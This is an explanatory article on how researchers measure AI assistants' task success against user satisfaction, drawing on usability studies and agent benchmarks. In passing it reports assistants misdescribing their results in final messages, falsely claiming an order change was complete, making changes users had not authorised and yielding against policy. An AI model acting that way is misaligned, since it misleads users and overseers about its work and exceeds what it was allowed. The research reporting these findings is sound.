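# Measuring user satisfaction with how AI assistants complete tasks

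## Task success, user satisfaction and preferences about how work is done

An AI assistant is a computer system that carries out tasks for a person, either by answering or by acting through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. People who build and compare assistants want to know whether an assistant reached the required result (task success) and how well its user felt served (user satisfaction). The two often differ. For example, an assistant can book the right flight but annoy its user with needless questions, or it can fail and still get a good rating because the user has not yet noticed the failure. Researchers who measure satisfaction draw on several decades of usability testing and on newer automated tests for language models.

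### How an assistant works through a task

Most current assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce language and, increasingly, to operate other software. *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers from the AI developer Anthropic, describes the loop in which the model works. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, then replies in text, calls one or more tools, or does both. The software around the model runs those tools and returns the results, and the model decides what to do next. The loop ends when the model writes a message that calls no tool, which is the report the user reads. In the guide's example, a user asks the assistant to fix some failing software tests. The assistant runs the tests, opens two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports that they all pass.

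The user may also take part while the work is under way. The assistant can stop to ask a question, or the software can issue an approval request, which holds back an action until the user agrees to it. Developers control how often approval is needed. They can allow file edits automatically, require approval for every action, or restrict the assistant to drawing up a plan. They can also cap the number of steps and the running cost. Two users who receive the same finished work may therefore have had quite different experiences along the way.

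### How a benchmark checks the result

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, which is everything the assistant wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, an assistant's message that it has booked a flight is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

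τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, applies this idea to customer service in online retail and air travel. A simulated user, which is a language model with instructions to play a customer with certain goals, talks to the assistant. The assistant has to look up records, follow company policy and make changes in a database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a run passes if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the assistant's messages contain all the information that the task calls for, which a program checks by matching text. The score is pass or fail, and the customer's mood does not enter into it.

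This kind of check takes little effort to repeat, and two testers who run it on the same transcript will get the same answer. But it can misjudge the service. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. Safety researchers worry more about checks that pass runs they should fail. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 2,211 runs of office tasks. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also included a change the user had not authorised, and a check of the goal alone would pass them. Much of this came from ambiguous instructions, since the share was 4.1% on tasks without ambiguity.

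### Two hotel bookings

A hypothetical case shows what a check of task success can miss. A user asks for a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights in May, near the conference centre, for at most €150 a night. Assistant A asks six questions, about the bed, breakfast, street noise, cancellation terms, loyalty card and payment method, which take the user ten minutes to answer. It then books a refundable room for €280 in total. Assistant B asks nothing and, within a minute, books a similar but non-refundable room in the same hotel for €230 in total. Both assistants succeed, because the hotel's database shows a valid reservation for the right dates and under the price limit in each case.

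Whether either assistant satisfies a user depends on who the user is. A wedding guest with fixed dates and a busy day will prefer Assistant B, which saves her €50 and doesn't interrupt her. A consultant whose client may still move the meeting will prefer Assistant A because he can cancel the room, and he may be glad it asked him. Neither assistant will satisfy a nurse between shifts who wants no questions but won't risk losing a prepayment. She needs one that picks the refundable rate without asking.

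The nurse's case involves two different preferences. A process preference is how a user wants a task done, such as how often they want to be asked or how much they want to be shown. A risk preference is how much uncertainty or possible loss a user accepts, and which actions they want to approve first. The nurse has the wedding guest's process preference and the consultant's risk preference, so a single setting from "cautious" to "bold" would not fit her.

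However, a cautious choice does not always show a risk preference. Let *p* be the chance that the consultant's meeting moves. Assistant B's room costs €230 whether or not he travels. Assistant A's refundable room costs €280 only if he travels, so its average cost is 280 × (1 − *p*). The costs are equal when *p* is 50/280, or about 18%. Above that, the refundable room is cheaper on average, and even a user who does not mind risk should take it. A user who puts the chance at 5% and still wants the refundable room does show a risk preference, because he is willing to pay €36 more on average (€266 instead of €230) to avoid a possible loss.

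The ten minutes of questions count too, and comparing them with money requires a trade-off weight, which is a number for how much one feature of the service counts against another for a given user. Suppose the consultant puts the chance of a change at 30%, which brings the average cost of Assistant A's room down to €196, and values his time at €1 a minute. Assistant A then costs him €206 in money and time, against €230 for Assistant B. If he values his time at €4 a minute, with the same bookings and the same risk, Assistant A costs him €236, and he would be better off with Assistant B. Users don't have such numbers in mind, so researchers have to estimate them from ratings or choices, as the PARADISE method did for spoken dialogue systems in 1997.

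A user's rating can also depend on when they give it. If Assistant B reports only that it has booked a room for €230, the consultant may give it five stars on the spot and two stars a week later, when he reads the hotel's terms. The five stars are a rating at delivery, which a user gives when the assistant reports that it is done and before checking the result. The two stars are a verified rating, which a user gives after seeing what the assistant did.

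### Content, presentation and conduct

Personalisation means fitting an assistant to one person, and for most of its history the term has referred to what a system writes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the goal as matching a model's output to one person's preferences in content and style. Content is what the assistant recommends or states, such as a hotel by the river. Style, or presentation, covers tone, length and layout.

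An assistant with tools also has to decide when to ask, act, stop and spend the user's money, and these decisions make up its conduct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *PrefIx*. They take content and presentation from earlier work and argue that tool use adds a range of interaction behaviour, including how often an assistant seeks confirmation and how it deals with errors. They argue for measuring this behaviour because an assistant can do a task correctly and still frustrate its user through excessive confirmations, opaque reasoning or bad pacing. The wedding guest and the consultant would have disagreed about the two hotel assistants even if both had offered the same rooms in the same friendly tone.

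The line between presentation and conduct is not sharp. A later benchmark paper, *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), groups tone and amount of explanation with autonomy and questioning as "interaction preferences", which it contrasts with preferences about content. To tell presentation from conduct, it seems reasonable to ask what a given sentence does for the user. "This rate is non-refundable" on a receipt is mostly a matter of presentation. Before payment, the same words give the user a chance to object, and whether to offer that chance is a matter of conduct.

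Preferences about how an assistant works also depend on the setting. The same benchmark is based on the premise that a person may let an assistant act alone at work but want to approve any message to family, and that one message sent too early can make the person demand confirmation from then on. A consultant who never risks a client's money may be willing to book his own holidays at non-refundable rates. Applying a preference from one part of a user's life to another is therefore risky.

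A database holds little evidence of tone or pacing, so testers who want to score them need a person or a program to read the transcript. One option is an LLM judge, a language model that scores a conversation or a piece of work in place of a human rater, usually against written criteria. In Anthropic's example of a support conversation, a program checks in the database whether the ticket is resolved, a counter checks that the exchange took fewer than ten turns, and an LLM judge decides whether the tone was appropriate.

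### Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction

Usability research divided service quality into components long before language models existed. The usual reference is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization as ISO 9241-11. It defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals, in particular circumstances, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", where resources include time, human effort, money and materials. Satisfaction is the extent to which users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

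Task success corresponds roughly to effectiveness, and Assistant A's ten minutes of questions and Assistant B's lower price both belong under efficiency. The lost prepayment counts as "harm from use", which includes financial harm and which ISO lists as an outcome separate from usability. The standard has no heading for conduct, so a tester who uses it has to look for conduct under several headings. For example, a needless question takes effort and may also irritate the user, and an unapproved purchase may cause harm and go against what the user expected.

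ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of a product. On this view, it makes little sense to call Assistant B usable without saying for whom. An average rating over many users can hide the difference between a delighted wedding guest and a furious consultant.

### Early evidence on how the measures relate

If effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction rose and fell together, testers could measure just one of them. Usability researchers examined whether they do by calculating correlations. A correlation, written *r*, ranges from −1 to 1. Two measures have a perfect straight-line relationship at 1, where they rise together, and at −1, where one falls as the other rises. At 0 they have no straight-line relationship. By a common convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts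 for.

Early results conflicted. Nielsen and Levy compared 57 studies and found that in about three-quarters of them users preferred the system they performed best with. In 2000, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk analysed one experiment and a selection of conference papers, found no correlation among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and advised testers to measure all three.

For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested raw data for 386 papers and obtained usable data from 73 studies. Effectiveness and efficiency correlated at 0.247, efficiency and satisfaction at 0.196, and effectiveness and satisfaction at only 0.164. Although 86% of the relevant studies showed a positive relation between effectiveness and satisfaction, how well people did accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how satisfied they were. Hornbæk and Law also looked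 at the few studies that asked people how accurate or how fast they had been. The correlations between these answers and measured accuracy or speed could not be distinguished from zero, but with only five or six studies per comparison, a moderate correlation remains possible.

Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found a much stronger connection. They collected data from 90 usability tests of products such as printers, websites and accounting software, with more than 2,000 users. Most of the satisfaction ratings used five- or seven-point scales for questions such as how easy a task was. A 4 is a good mark on a five-point scale but the midpoint of a seven-point one, so Sauro and Lewis converted every rating to a share of the scale's maximum. The correlations depended heavily on when the testers asked users for their ratings.

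| Correlation of satisfaction with | Rating after each task | One rating at the end of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Time taken | −0.47 | −0.25 |
| Errors | −0.44 | −0.16 |

The right-hand column is close to what Hornbæk and Law found, and most of the studies they analyzed asked about satisfaction only once or twice per participant. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably due to when users were asked. The type of task may explain more of it, since Sauro and Lewis mostly had closed office tasks such as filing an expense report, where users can easily see whether they have finished. Even with their correlation of 0.51, completion explains only about a quarter of the variation in satisfaction. Researchers relating satisfaction to success should at least ask about each task separately, and they will probably still need both measures.

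The people in these tests did the work themselves, whereas an assistant works partly out of its user's sight, which gives the user less to go on when rating it. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016) looked at voice-controlled assistants and found that the sources of satisfaction varied by task. Completion was very important for making a phone call, while the amount of effort required from the user was key for planning a night out. Satisfaction can be even less closely tied to task success with the tool-using assistants of 2026. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found dissatisfaction with some successful tasks and satisfaction with some failed ones, and *GAUGE* (2026) found that satisfaction ratings carried almost no information about task success.

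## Testing whether success and satisfaction come apart

A tester can check whether success and satisfaction diverge for a given assistant by scoring the same runs for both and cross-tabulating the results. *GAUGE* includes such a table for customer-service conversations, and *PersonaCUABench* makes a similar comparison for web browser tasks. The two studies differ on how weak the connection is, and much of that difference probably comes from what their raters knew.

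### The two-by-two test

The tester first runs the assistant on a set of tasks and records whether each result passes a fixed check. Raters who don't know the outcome of the check then score every run for satisfaction. A cut-off, such as 5 or more on a seven-point scale, turns each score into "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The tester should choose the cut-off before looking at the results, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that makes them most striking.

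Every run now belongs in one of four cells. These are the counts for 150 conversations that three people rated for *GAUGE*:

| | Task failed | Task succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 110 |
| Total | 86 | 64 | 150 |

Of the 40 conversations in which the rater was satisfied, 23 (57.5%) failed. The tester can interpret this rate only by comparing it with the failure rate over all runs (the base rate), which is 86 out of 150, or 57.3%. If high ratings were a sign of success, the conversations with satisfied raters would have failed much less often than the rest. They failed about as often, so knowing that a rater was satisfied doesn't help predict whether the task succeeded.

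The comparison with the overall failure rate matters because that rate depends on which runs the tester picked. Suppose an assistant fails 5% of its tasks, and 5% of its satisfied users had a failed task. The ratings are then as uninformative as those in the table, even though a 5% failure rate would alarm nobody. A 20% failure rate among satisfied users would be a fairly good result if 60% of all runs had failed.

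With only 40 satisfied conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the 57.5% is about 42% to 71%, so the table alone can't rule out a moderate connection in either direction. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on each side would take about 375 satisfied conversations. Calculating a correlation as well would therefore help, because it uses the whole rating scale and needs no cut-off. Repeating the table for each type of task would also help. If airline tasks are both harder and more pleasant to talk through than retail tasks, pooling them can hide a connection that exists within each type.

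### Ratings of customer-service conversations

Amazon researchers wrote *GAUGE* to audit a common way of choosing which version of an assistant to release. Simulated users talk to each version, an LLM judge scores the transcripts, and the developer releases the version with the higher average score. The retail and airline tasks came from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with a similar database check.

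The three annotators each rated all 150 conversations from 1 to 7. They saw only the messages a customer would see and didn't know which tasks had succeeded. Their agreement was good (0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), so careless rating is an unlikely explanation for the result. The correlation between their combined rating and success was −0.147. Failed conversations were rated slightly higher, although a correlation this size could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). When any one annotator was left out, the failure rate among satisfied conversations stayed between 56.4% and 60.5%. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return predicted success no better.

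In one of the failed conversations, a customer asked the assistant to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-neck version. The assistant verified his identity, listed the options and reported that it had made both changes. The panel gave it 5.5 out of 7. But the assistant had left one pending order unchanged, and the customer could not have known this from the conversation.

The correlation may be negative because some customer-service tasks require the assistant to refuse requests that company policy forbids. An assistant that gives in pleases the customer but fails the check. This explanation would fit the results for airline tasks, where conversations that felt satisfying failed especially often, but the study didn't test it.

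The sample is also unusual because the 150 conversations appear to come from 12 configurations of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had deliberately restricted four of these with tight limits on steps, output length or errors. Three of the four got low average ratings, but the fourth, which had to stop after six steps and completed no tasks, averaged 4.64, the second-highest of the twelve. Because the sample includes these restricted configurations, the base rate of 57.3% doesn't describe a normal product, and it is unclear whether satisfaction would be equally uninformative for an assistant that rarely fails.

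The researchers also used language models as raters, on a much larger set of about 3,700 conversations with a wider range of assistants. The LLM proxy played an ordinary shopper and, like the human panel, read only the visible messages. The policy judge read everything, including the customer's goal and the assistant's tool calls, and had instructions to score policy compliance and task resolution first. The table includes the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 if the ratings were random.

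| Rater | Failure rate when satisfied | Base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel (150 conversations) | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| LLM proxy (large set) | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Policy judge (large set) | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The proxy's 32.7% and the panel's 57.5% aren't directly comparable, because the large set had fewer failures to begin with. When the proxy approved, the risk of failure was about a fifth below that set's base rate, and the proxy's AUC was at chance. When the policy judge approved, the risk was half the base rate. Language models filled both roles, so the difference probably comes from what they could read and what they had to look for.

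### Ranking assistants with an imperfect judge

The policy judge was wrong about many individual conversations, but it ranked assistants very well. The large set in *GAUGE* covers 25 configurations of 14 models from six developers, with most models run at two settings for output randomness. The judge's average scores for these configurations had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their success rates.

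This is possible because averaging cancels many of the judge's individual errors and because the configurations differed so much. Their success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, and even an imprecise judge can tell those two extremes apart. Of the 211 pairs whose success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the judge preferred the less successful configuration in only 0.9%.

Among the 87 closer pairs, however, it preferred the worse one 27 times, or 31%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The confidence interval is wide, from 11.6% to 50.0%, partly because many of the pairs share a model. When two assistants are nearly equal, small biases in the judge can outweigh the difference between them. For instance, the two strongest judges both put OpenAI's three configurations in the top three places, although the database check ranked two of them seventh and ninth. Compared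 with GPT-5.5 as a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 also favoured Claude models by about 0.75 points out of 7.

Averaging four judges' scores didn't help, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The average still got 27 of the 87 pairs wrong. Letting the judge abstain when its two scores were too close reduced the error rate to 14.8%, but it then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

Some of these apparent errors may be correct rankings, because the assistant with the lower measured success rate could really be the better one. The success rates of the better assistants have a standard error of about three percentage points, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by about eight points either way. Even so, a judge with a correlation of 0.94 is a poor basis for a developer to choose between two good versions, though it can catch a broken one. Release decisions usually involve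 close candidates, and in the top half of this ranking 55% of pairs were less than ten points apart.

### The same task for different people

*PersonaCUABench* tests assistants that operate a web browser. Its 74 tasks consist of 38 information tasks on live websites, such as comparing products, and 36 action tasks on replicas of real sites, such as sending an email or booking a stay. A simulated user with one of 44 personas rewrites the original instruction the way such a person would put it, then answers the assistant's questions. Each of 11 subject areas has four personas: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical person with a deadline. In these runs, the assistant sees neither the original instruction nor the persona's profile. For comparison, each assistant also gets every task in its original wording. Testing nine models this way takes 3,330 runs.

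Task completion, the share of the original requirements that the assistant met, fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the personas. It fell for all nine models, and most for requests from older adults (0.402). In 1,230 runs, the assistant did worse for the persona than with the original wording. Most often (59.9% of these runs), it acted on what the user had asked for but got something wrong. In 17.1%, it missed only things that the user had never mentioned. In another 11.2%, it stopped because the user had asked it to, for example to review a draft before anything went out. The check counted these as failures because the original instruction was to send it.

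After each run, the simulated user rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5. Of the 646 persona runs that met every requirement, 62.7% got the top rating and 25.9% got a 3 or lower. For fully successful runs with the original wording, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. The assistants may have served the personas less well even when they completed the tasks, but some of the gap may arise because a simulated user with particular tastes rates more strictly. The simulated user had no profile in the runs with the original wording, and ratings with a profile were lower for failed runs too.

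For action tasks, the simulated user gave a second rating after seeing what had changed on the site. The average rating of failed runs fell from 3.55 at delivery to 2.39 after this check, and the share that the user believed were done fell from 56% to 27%. Part of this drop is artificial. When the assistant had stopped at the user's request, the rating fell from 3.69 to 1.86, because the simulated user still held the original instruction and now saw that nothing had been sent. A real person who had asked for a draft would be unlikely to mind this. The researchers therefore use the rating at delivery to measure whether the assistant served the user. But ratings also fell from 3.25 to 2.42 among the other action runs that had lost points, so seeing the result does seem to matter.

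All these ratings come from GPT-5.6-terra, a language model simulating the users. Two human annotators rated the runs for 22 of the tasks, and at delivery their scores matched the simulated user's exactly only about 37% of the time, though they were within one point nearly 80% of the time. The simulated user can also be erratic. In one task, it played an older adult who wanted to confirm a fixed price before the assistant sent a job offer to a freelancer. Two assistants stopped before sending the offer, but one received 5 out of 5 and the other received 2. Single ratings in this study are therefore weak evidence, while differences between large groups of runs are somewhat stronger evidence.

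Success and satisfaction were more closely related here than in *GAUGE*. On action tasks, the ratings had an AUC of 0.62 at delivery and 0.76 once verified, and on information tasks they correlated with the completion score at 0.59. One likely reason is that the simulated users could compare the assistant's report with the original instruction, while the annotators in the customer-service study had only the conversation. Real users are probably somewhere in between, since they know what they want but don't have an expert's checklist.

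### Why users and checks disagree

The simplest reason satisfaction can differ from success is that users often have only the assistant's report to go on, and the report may be wrong. In *PersonaCUABench*, the final message misdescribed the outcome in 45% of the information runs that had lost points and 26% of the action runs. Among action runs that failed for reasons other than a requested stop, those with a misleading message got higher ratings than those with an accurate one (3.47 against 3.13). An assistant can therefore get a lower satisfaction rating for reporting a failure accurately than for misreporting it.

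Users may miss a mistake even when all the information is on the screen, because people who need help with a problem often struggle to notice when the help is wrong. *GAUGE* includes a tutoring conversation about 11 players who each pass a ball to every other player three times. The AI tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The human rating was 10 out of 10.

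In other cases the user is right to be satisfied even though the run fails the check, because someone else defined success. The original instruction for one simulated user in *PersonaCUABench* named three businesses, but she asked only for a gym nearby. The assistant found her a different gym, which satisfied her but met none of the requirements. A check can also be too lenient. For a task that included sharing a holiday rental with a group chat, the check covered only the search criteria, so it passed a run in which the assistant had sent nothing.

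Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, point to the same weakness in τ-bench. Its check can reject a different but valid solution, and it gives the same pass to a completed request and a correct refusal, which are very different outcomes for a customer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, found a similar conflict when testing 20 models with simulated users in six areas of advice and service. The original score for their travel-planning tasks required the user to settle on an option, but some of the simulated users wanted to compare further or put off the decision. An assistant that respected this would have lost points, so they left travel out of their comparison of task scores and separately measured whether each assistant met users' expressed needs.

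Finally, users also complain about the interaction itself. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, asked 776 people to talk to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes and rate it. Of the 621 who complained about something, 42.8% mentioned a robotic or unnatural way of speaking, 23.0% slow responses, 17.2% long-winded answers and 6.9% missing confirmations or progress updates. Only 23.7% mentioned a failure to carry out the task. People tolerated some of these problems, since the assistant with the most complaints about slowness also had the highest average satisfaction.

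Satisfaction can also change while success stays the same. In a follow-up experiment, *PersonaCUABench* showed GPT-6 Astra each user's profile. The model then wrote longer answers for experts on information tasks. The experts' average rating rose by 0.34 points even though no more of their requirements were met than before, so they gained something that the requirements check could not measure.

### Raters without a stake

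A critic could object that the annotators in *GAUGE* had no stake in the outcome. They read someone else's conversation about T-shirts, and their instructions were to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". A user waiting for the T-shirts might read the assistant's report more carefully and give a very different rating when the wrong shirt arrives. On this view, *GAUGE* found no connection between satisfaction and success because its annotators were told to ignore success.

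The instructions do push raters away from the outcome, and we can't tell from the study how they would have rated without them. But two other sets of human ratings suggest that the instructions don't fully explain the result. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks. The participants knew the customer's goal, talked to the assistant themselves and then answered questions about success and service quality. The pass-or-fail score was still "largely orthogonal to human-perceived quality". These participants were more involved than the annotators, although they too had no real order at stake and couldn't look into the database.

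The other set is 50 tutoring conversations with human ratings, which *GAUGE* took from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena. Of the 31 conversations rated 8 or more out of 10, 12 (38.7%) contained a wrong answer. This shows that satisfied people can miss errors outside customer service too, but it doesn't complete the two-by-two test because there is no base rate to compare the 38.7% with. If most of the other 19 conversations contained a wrong answer, the ratings would be quite informative.

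The verified ratings in *PersonaCUABench* suggest that seeing the result matters a good deal even without a stake. A simulated user has nothing to lose at delivery or after verification, yet its ratings separated success from failure much better once it had information about what had happened on the site. So the objection seems right about verified ratings but weaker for ratings at delivery. When the assistant says it has finished, a customer with a real order is in much the same position as the annotators, unless having something at stake makes the customer check the order before rating. Later the customer will find out what happened and may regret having delegated the task at all (delegation regret). None of these studies varied the stake while keeping everything else the same. The PULSE framework, which collects ratings from programmers during their own work, comes closer to real stakes.

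### Averages over assistants and single conversations

The voice-assistant study by Gan and colleagues at first seems to contradict this. In 284 of its conversations, people had to complete a task with the assistant's tools, such as booking a flight or arranging a meeting, and software recorded what share of the steps the assistant completed. That share had a correlation of 0.87 with satisfaction.

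This study's conditions were more favourable to a connection between success and satisfaction. Participants carried out the tasks themselves, could follow their progress on screen as they spoke, and earned an extra dollar for completing the task. These features may well have brought their ratings closer to the outcome, but the study can't show which of them had this effect.

More importantly, the 0.87 is a correlation between seven pairs of averages, one for each assistant. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.98. Even among these seven, completing more steps didn't always go with higher satisfaction. GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 55.7% of the steps and averaged 3.52 out of 6 for satisfaction, while Qwen3-Omni completed only 36.6% and averaged 3.73.

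A correlation between averages can also be far higher than the correlation across single conversations. A person's rating of one conversation depends on their mood, their patience and the task they had. Averaging over 40 conversations largely cancels out these influences and leaves the general quality of the assistant. If better assistants both complete more steps and sound more pleasant, the two averages will rise together, even if people who use the same assistant are no happier when it succeeds.

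The study's own numbers show how large this effect can be. A correlation is the covariance of two measures (how much they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Across the seven assistants, the standard deviation is about 0.135 for average progress and 0.75 for average satisfaction. The correlation between these averages is 0.87, so their covariance is 0.87 × 0.135 × 0.75, or about 0.088. Single conversations vary much more. The standard errors that Gan and colleagues give for each assistant suggest standard deviations over all conversations of about 0.40 for progress and 1.65 for satisfaction. If progress and satisfaction were unrelated within each assistant, the differences between assistants would still produce a covariance of about 0.088 over all conversations, but the correlation would be 0.088 / (0.40 × 1.65), or about 0.13. Progress would then explain less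 than 2% of the variation in satisfaction.

The study doesn't give the correlation for single conversations. It is probably higher than 0.13, since people could watch their progress on the screen, but the calculation shows that a correlation of 0.87 between averages is compatible with almost no connection for individual users. In the same study, averaging by assistant raised the correlation between users' satisfaction and their own ratings of the assistant's effectiveness from 0.781 to 0.957.

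*GAUGE* shows a similar contrast. Its LLM proxy was no better than chance at telling successful conversations from failed ones, yet its average ratings for the 25 configurations have a rank correlation of about 0.84 with their success rates. The proxy is still not a safe way to choose between assistants, because it rated the worse configuration higher in 10.4% of the pairs that were at least ten points apart and in 29.9% of the closer pairs. The policy judge was almost never wrong on the pairs that were at least ten points apart.

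The correlation a tester needs therefore depends on what the tester is trying to decide. Average satisfaction can help a developer weed out clearly inferior assistants. But to find out whether a five-star rating means that a particular customer's order went through, the developer needs the correlation across individual runs, preferably for one assistant and one type of task at a time.

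## Turning preferences about interaction into behaviour that can be scored

Before a developer can test a complaint such as "this assistant is annoying", they have to find out which behaviour annoyed the user, what the user would have preferred, and where the record of the run shows the difference. For example, if an assistant asks permission before each of five file edits, the user may have wanted one request covering all five. The developer can measure the difference by counting the requests in the transcript.

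There are two main ways to turn preferences about interaction into a score. *PrefIx* compares the assistant's behaviour with what a particular user wants. *AURA* (2025), originally called PIPA, scores how well the assistant handles each stage of the work, whoever the user is.

### Fourteen attributes

Li and colleagues divide preferences about interaction into 14 attributes in four groups. Each attribute has two or three settings, for a total of 31.

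| Group | Attribute | What the user may want |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and auditability | Choice of tool | An explanation with reasons; a brief mention; nothing |
| | Parameters (the values entered into a tool) | All values with reasons; the key values; nothing |
| | Sources | Sources cited; sources only on request |
| Interaction pace and flow | Confirmation | Before every action; once per group of actions; never |
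| | Presentation of results | Short and linear; a summary with details on demand |
| | Collecting information | All questions at once; a few at a time |
| | Resolving ambiguity | All at once; one point at a time |
| | Chains of actions | In parallel, for speed; one by one, with updates |
| Strategy and initiative | Initiative | Act without prompting; wait for a go-ahead |
| | Number of options | Pick the best tool; run several and compare |
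| Robustness and adaptability | After a failure | Stop; carry on with the remaining work |
| | Switching tools | Automatically; only with approval |
| | Retrying | Silently; only after asking |
| | Reporting errors | A short notice; an explanation of the cause |

Most of these are process preferences, although the settings for sources and results are largely about presentation. The confirmation setting also overlaps with risk preference, because a user who wants to approve every action may like to follow the work or may fear one particular mistake, and the setting doesn't distinguish the two.

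### Recording questions as tool calls

An assistant's questions and explanations normally reach the user as plain text, which a program can't easily count or classify. *PrefIx* therefore adds 13 tools for interacting with the user to the assistant's task tools. Ten display information without interrupting the work, such as the name of the next tool or a report of a failure. The other three ask the user for confirmation, missing information or clarification, and the assistant must wait for a reply. The same log records the use of these tools and the task actions, so a tester can see whether a confirmation came before or after the action it was for.

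The tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an established test of how accurately models use tools. Its original requests are so detailed that they leave assistants little room to behave differently from one another. Li and colleagues had a language model merge them into broader requests while keeping the details that determine the correct tool calls. GPT-4.1 then plays a user with one of the 31 settings and must reveal the preference through its behaviour without ever stating it. For example, a simulated user who wants no confirmations may become impatient when the assistant asks for one mid-task.

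A drawback of this method is that the scores partly measure how well a model follows the benchmark's format. Under the assistant's instructions, a question in plain text does not count as a confirmation, and leaving out an applicable interaction tool counts as a failure. A real user would hardly care whether "Shall I go ahead?" came from a tool or from ordinary text. To apply the method to an existing product, a tester would also have to label the questions its assistant asks in plain text.

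### From a confirmation preference to a score

Suppose the consultant from the hotel example asks an assistant to cancel one room and book another. This takes two actions, and the expected sequence depends on how often he wants to confirm.

| Confirmation setting | Expected sequence |
|---|---|
| Never | Cancel, book |
| Once per group of actions | Ask, cancel, book |
| Before every action | Ask, cancel, ask, book |

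If the assistant asks once and then does both, the run should get a different score under each of the three settings. It does exactly what the middle setting requires. But it interrupts a user who wants no confirmations once unnecessarily, and it makes the booking without asking a user who wants to approve every action.

In *PrefIx*, four LLM judges assign the score. Each judge reads the transcript, the expected sequence and a description of the user's preference, then rates preference alignment from 1 to 5. A 1 means the assistant repeatedly acted against the preference, a 3 means it followed the preference in some turns and ignored it in others, and a 5 means it followed the preference throughout. The judge must justify the rating in a sentence or two and point to specific turns. The run above should get a 5 under the middle setting and perhaps a 3 if the user wanted to approve every action.

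A program could also compare the two sequences directly, but it would need a suitable formula. Li and colleagues use the following one to check whether the assistant carried out the task correctly:

accuracy = (expected calls that the assistant made) / (all expected calls)

This formula ignores surplus calls. An assistant that asks before both actions has still made every call on the "never" list, so it would score 100% despite two unwanted interruptions. A score for confirmations has to count both missing and surplus requests, and one simple option is 1 − (missing + surplus) / (number of actions). The assistant that asked twice would then score 0 with a user who wanted no requests, and the assistant that asked once would score 0.5 with a user who wanted two. The program would also have to check that each request came before its action, because a confirmation is useless once the assistant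 has paid for the room.

### What changes when the assistant can learn the preference

Li and colleagues tested four models from 2025 under two conditions. In the baseline, the assistant got general instructions but no information about the user. In the adaptation condition, it also got a sample of past conversation from which it could infer the user's preference. Each model completed 283 conversations per condition. Besides preference alignment, the judges rated seven dimensions of the user's experience from 1 to 5. The scores below are averages over the four models.

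| Dimension | What a top score requires | Baseline | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative timing | Acts at the right moment, without needless pauses | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Interaction coherence | Does not contradict or repeat itself | 3.43 | 3.59 |
| Intent alignment drift | Keeps to what the user currently wants | 4.34 | 4.48 |
| Commitment consistency | Does what it promised or explains why not | 4.16 | 4.35 |
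| Interaction efficiency | Takes as few turns as possible | 2.78 | 3.00 |
| Cognitive load | Makes progress clear and reduces the user's mental effort | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Overall experience | Orderly, reliable and not annoying | 3.33 | 3.76 |

The average experience score rose by 7.6% (about 0.27 points on the five-point scale) and preference alignment by 18.5% (about 0.61 points). All four models also made more of the correct tool calls when they had the history, so adapting to the user did not make them worse at the task. The gains varied considerably between models.

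| Model | Gain in experience | Gain in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Li and colleagues suggest that models with a strong baseline had less room to improve. This may be true of Claude Opus 4.5, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest baseline experience score of the four and still gained the most.

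The history may not explain all of the improvement, because the instructions also differed between the conditions. Only the instructions in the adaptation condition strongly encouraged the assistant to call several tools per turn and warned it of a penalty for unnecessary messages to the user. Both could make an assistant more efficient even if it learned nothing about the user. A cleaner comparison would use the same instructions and vary only the history.

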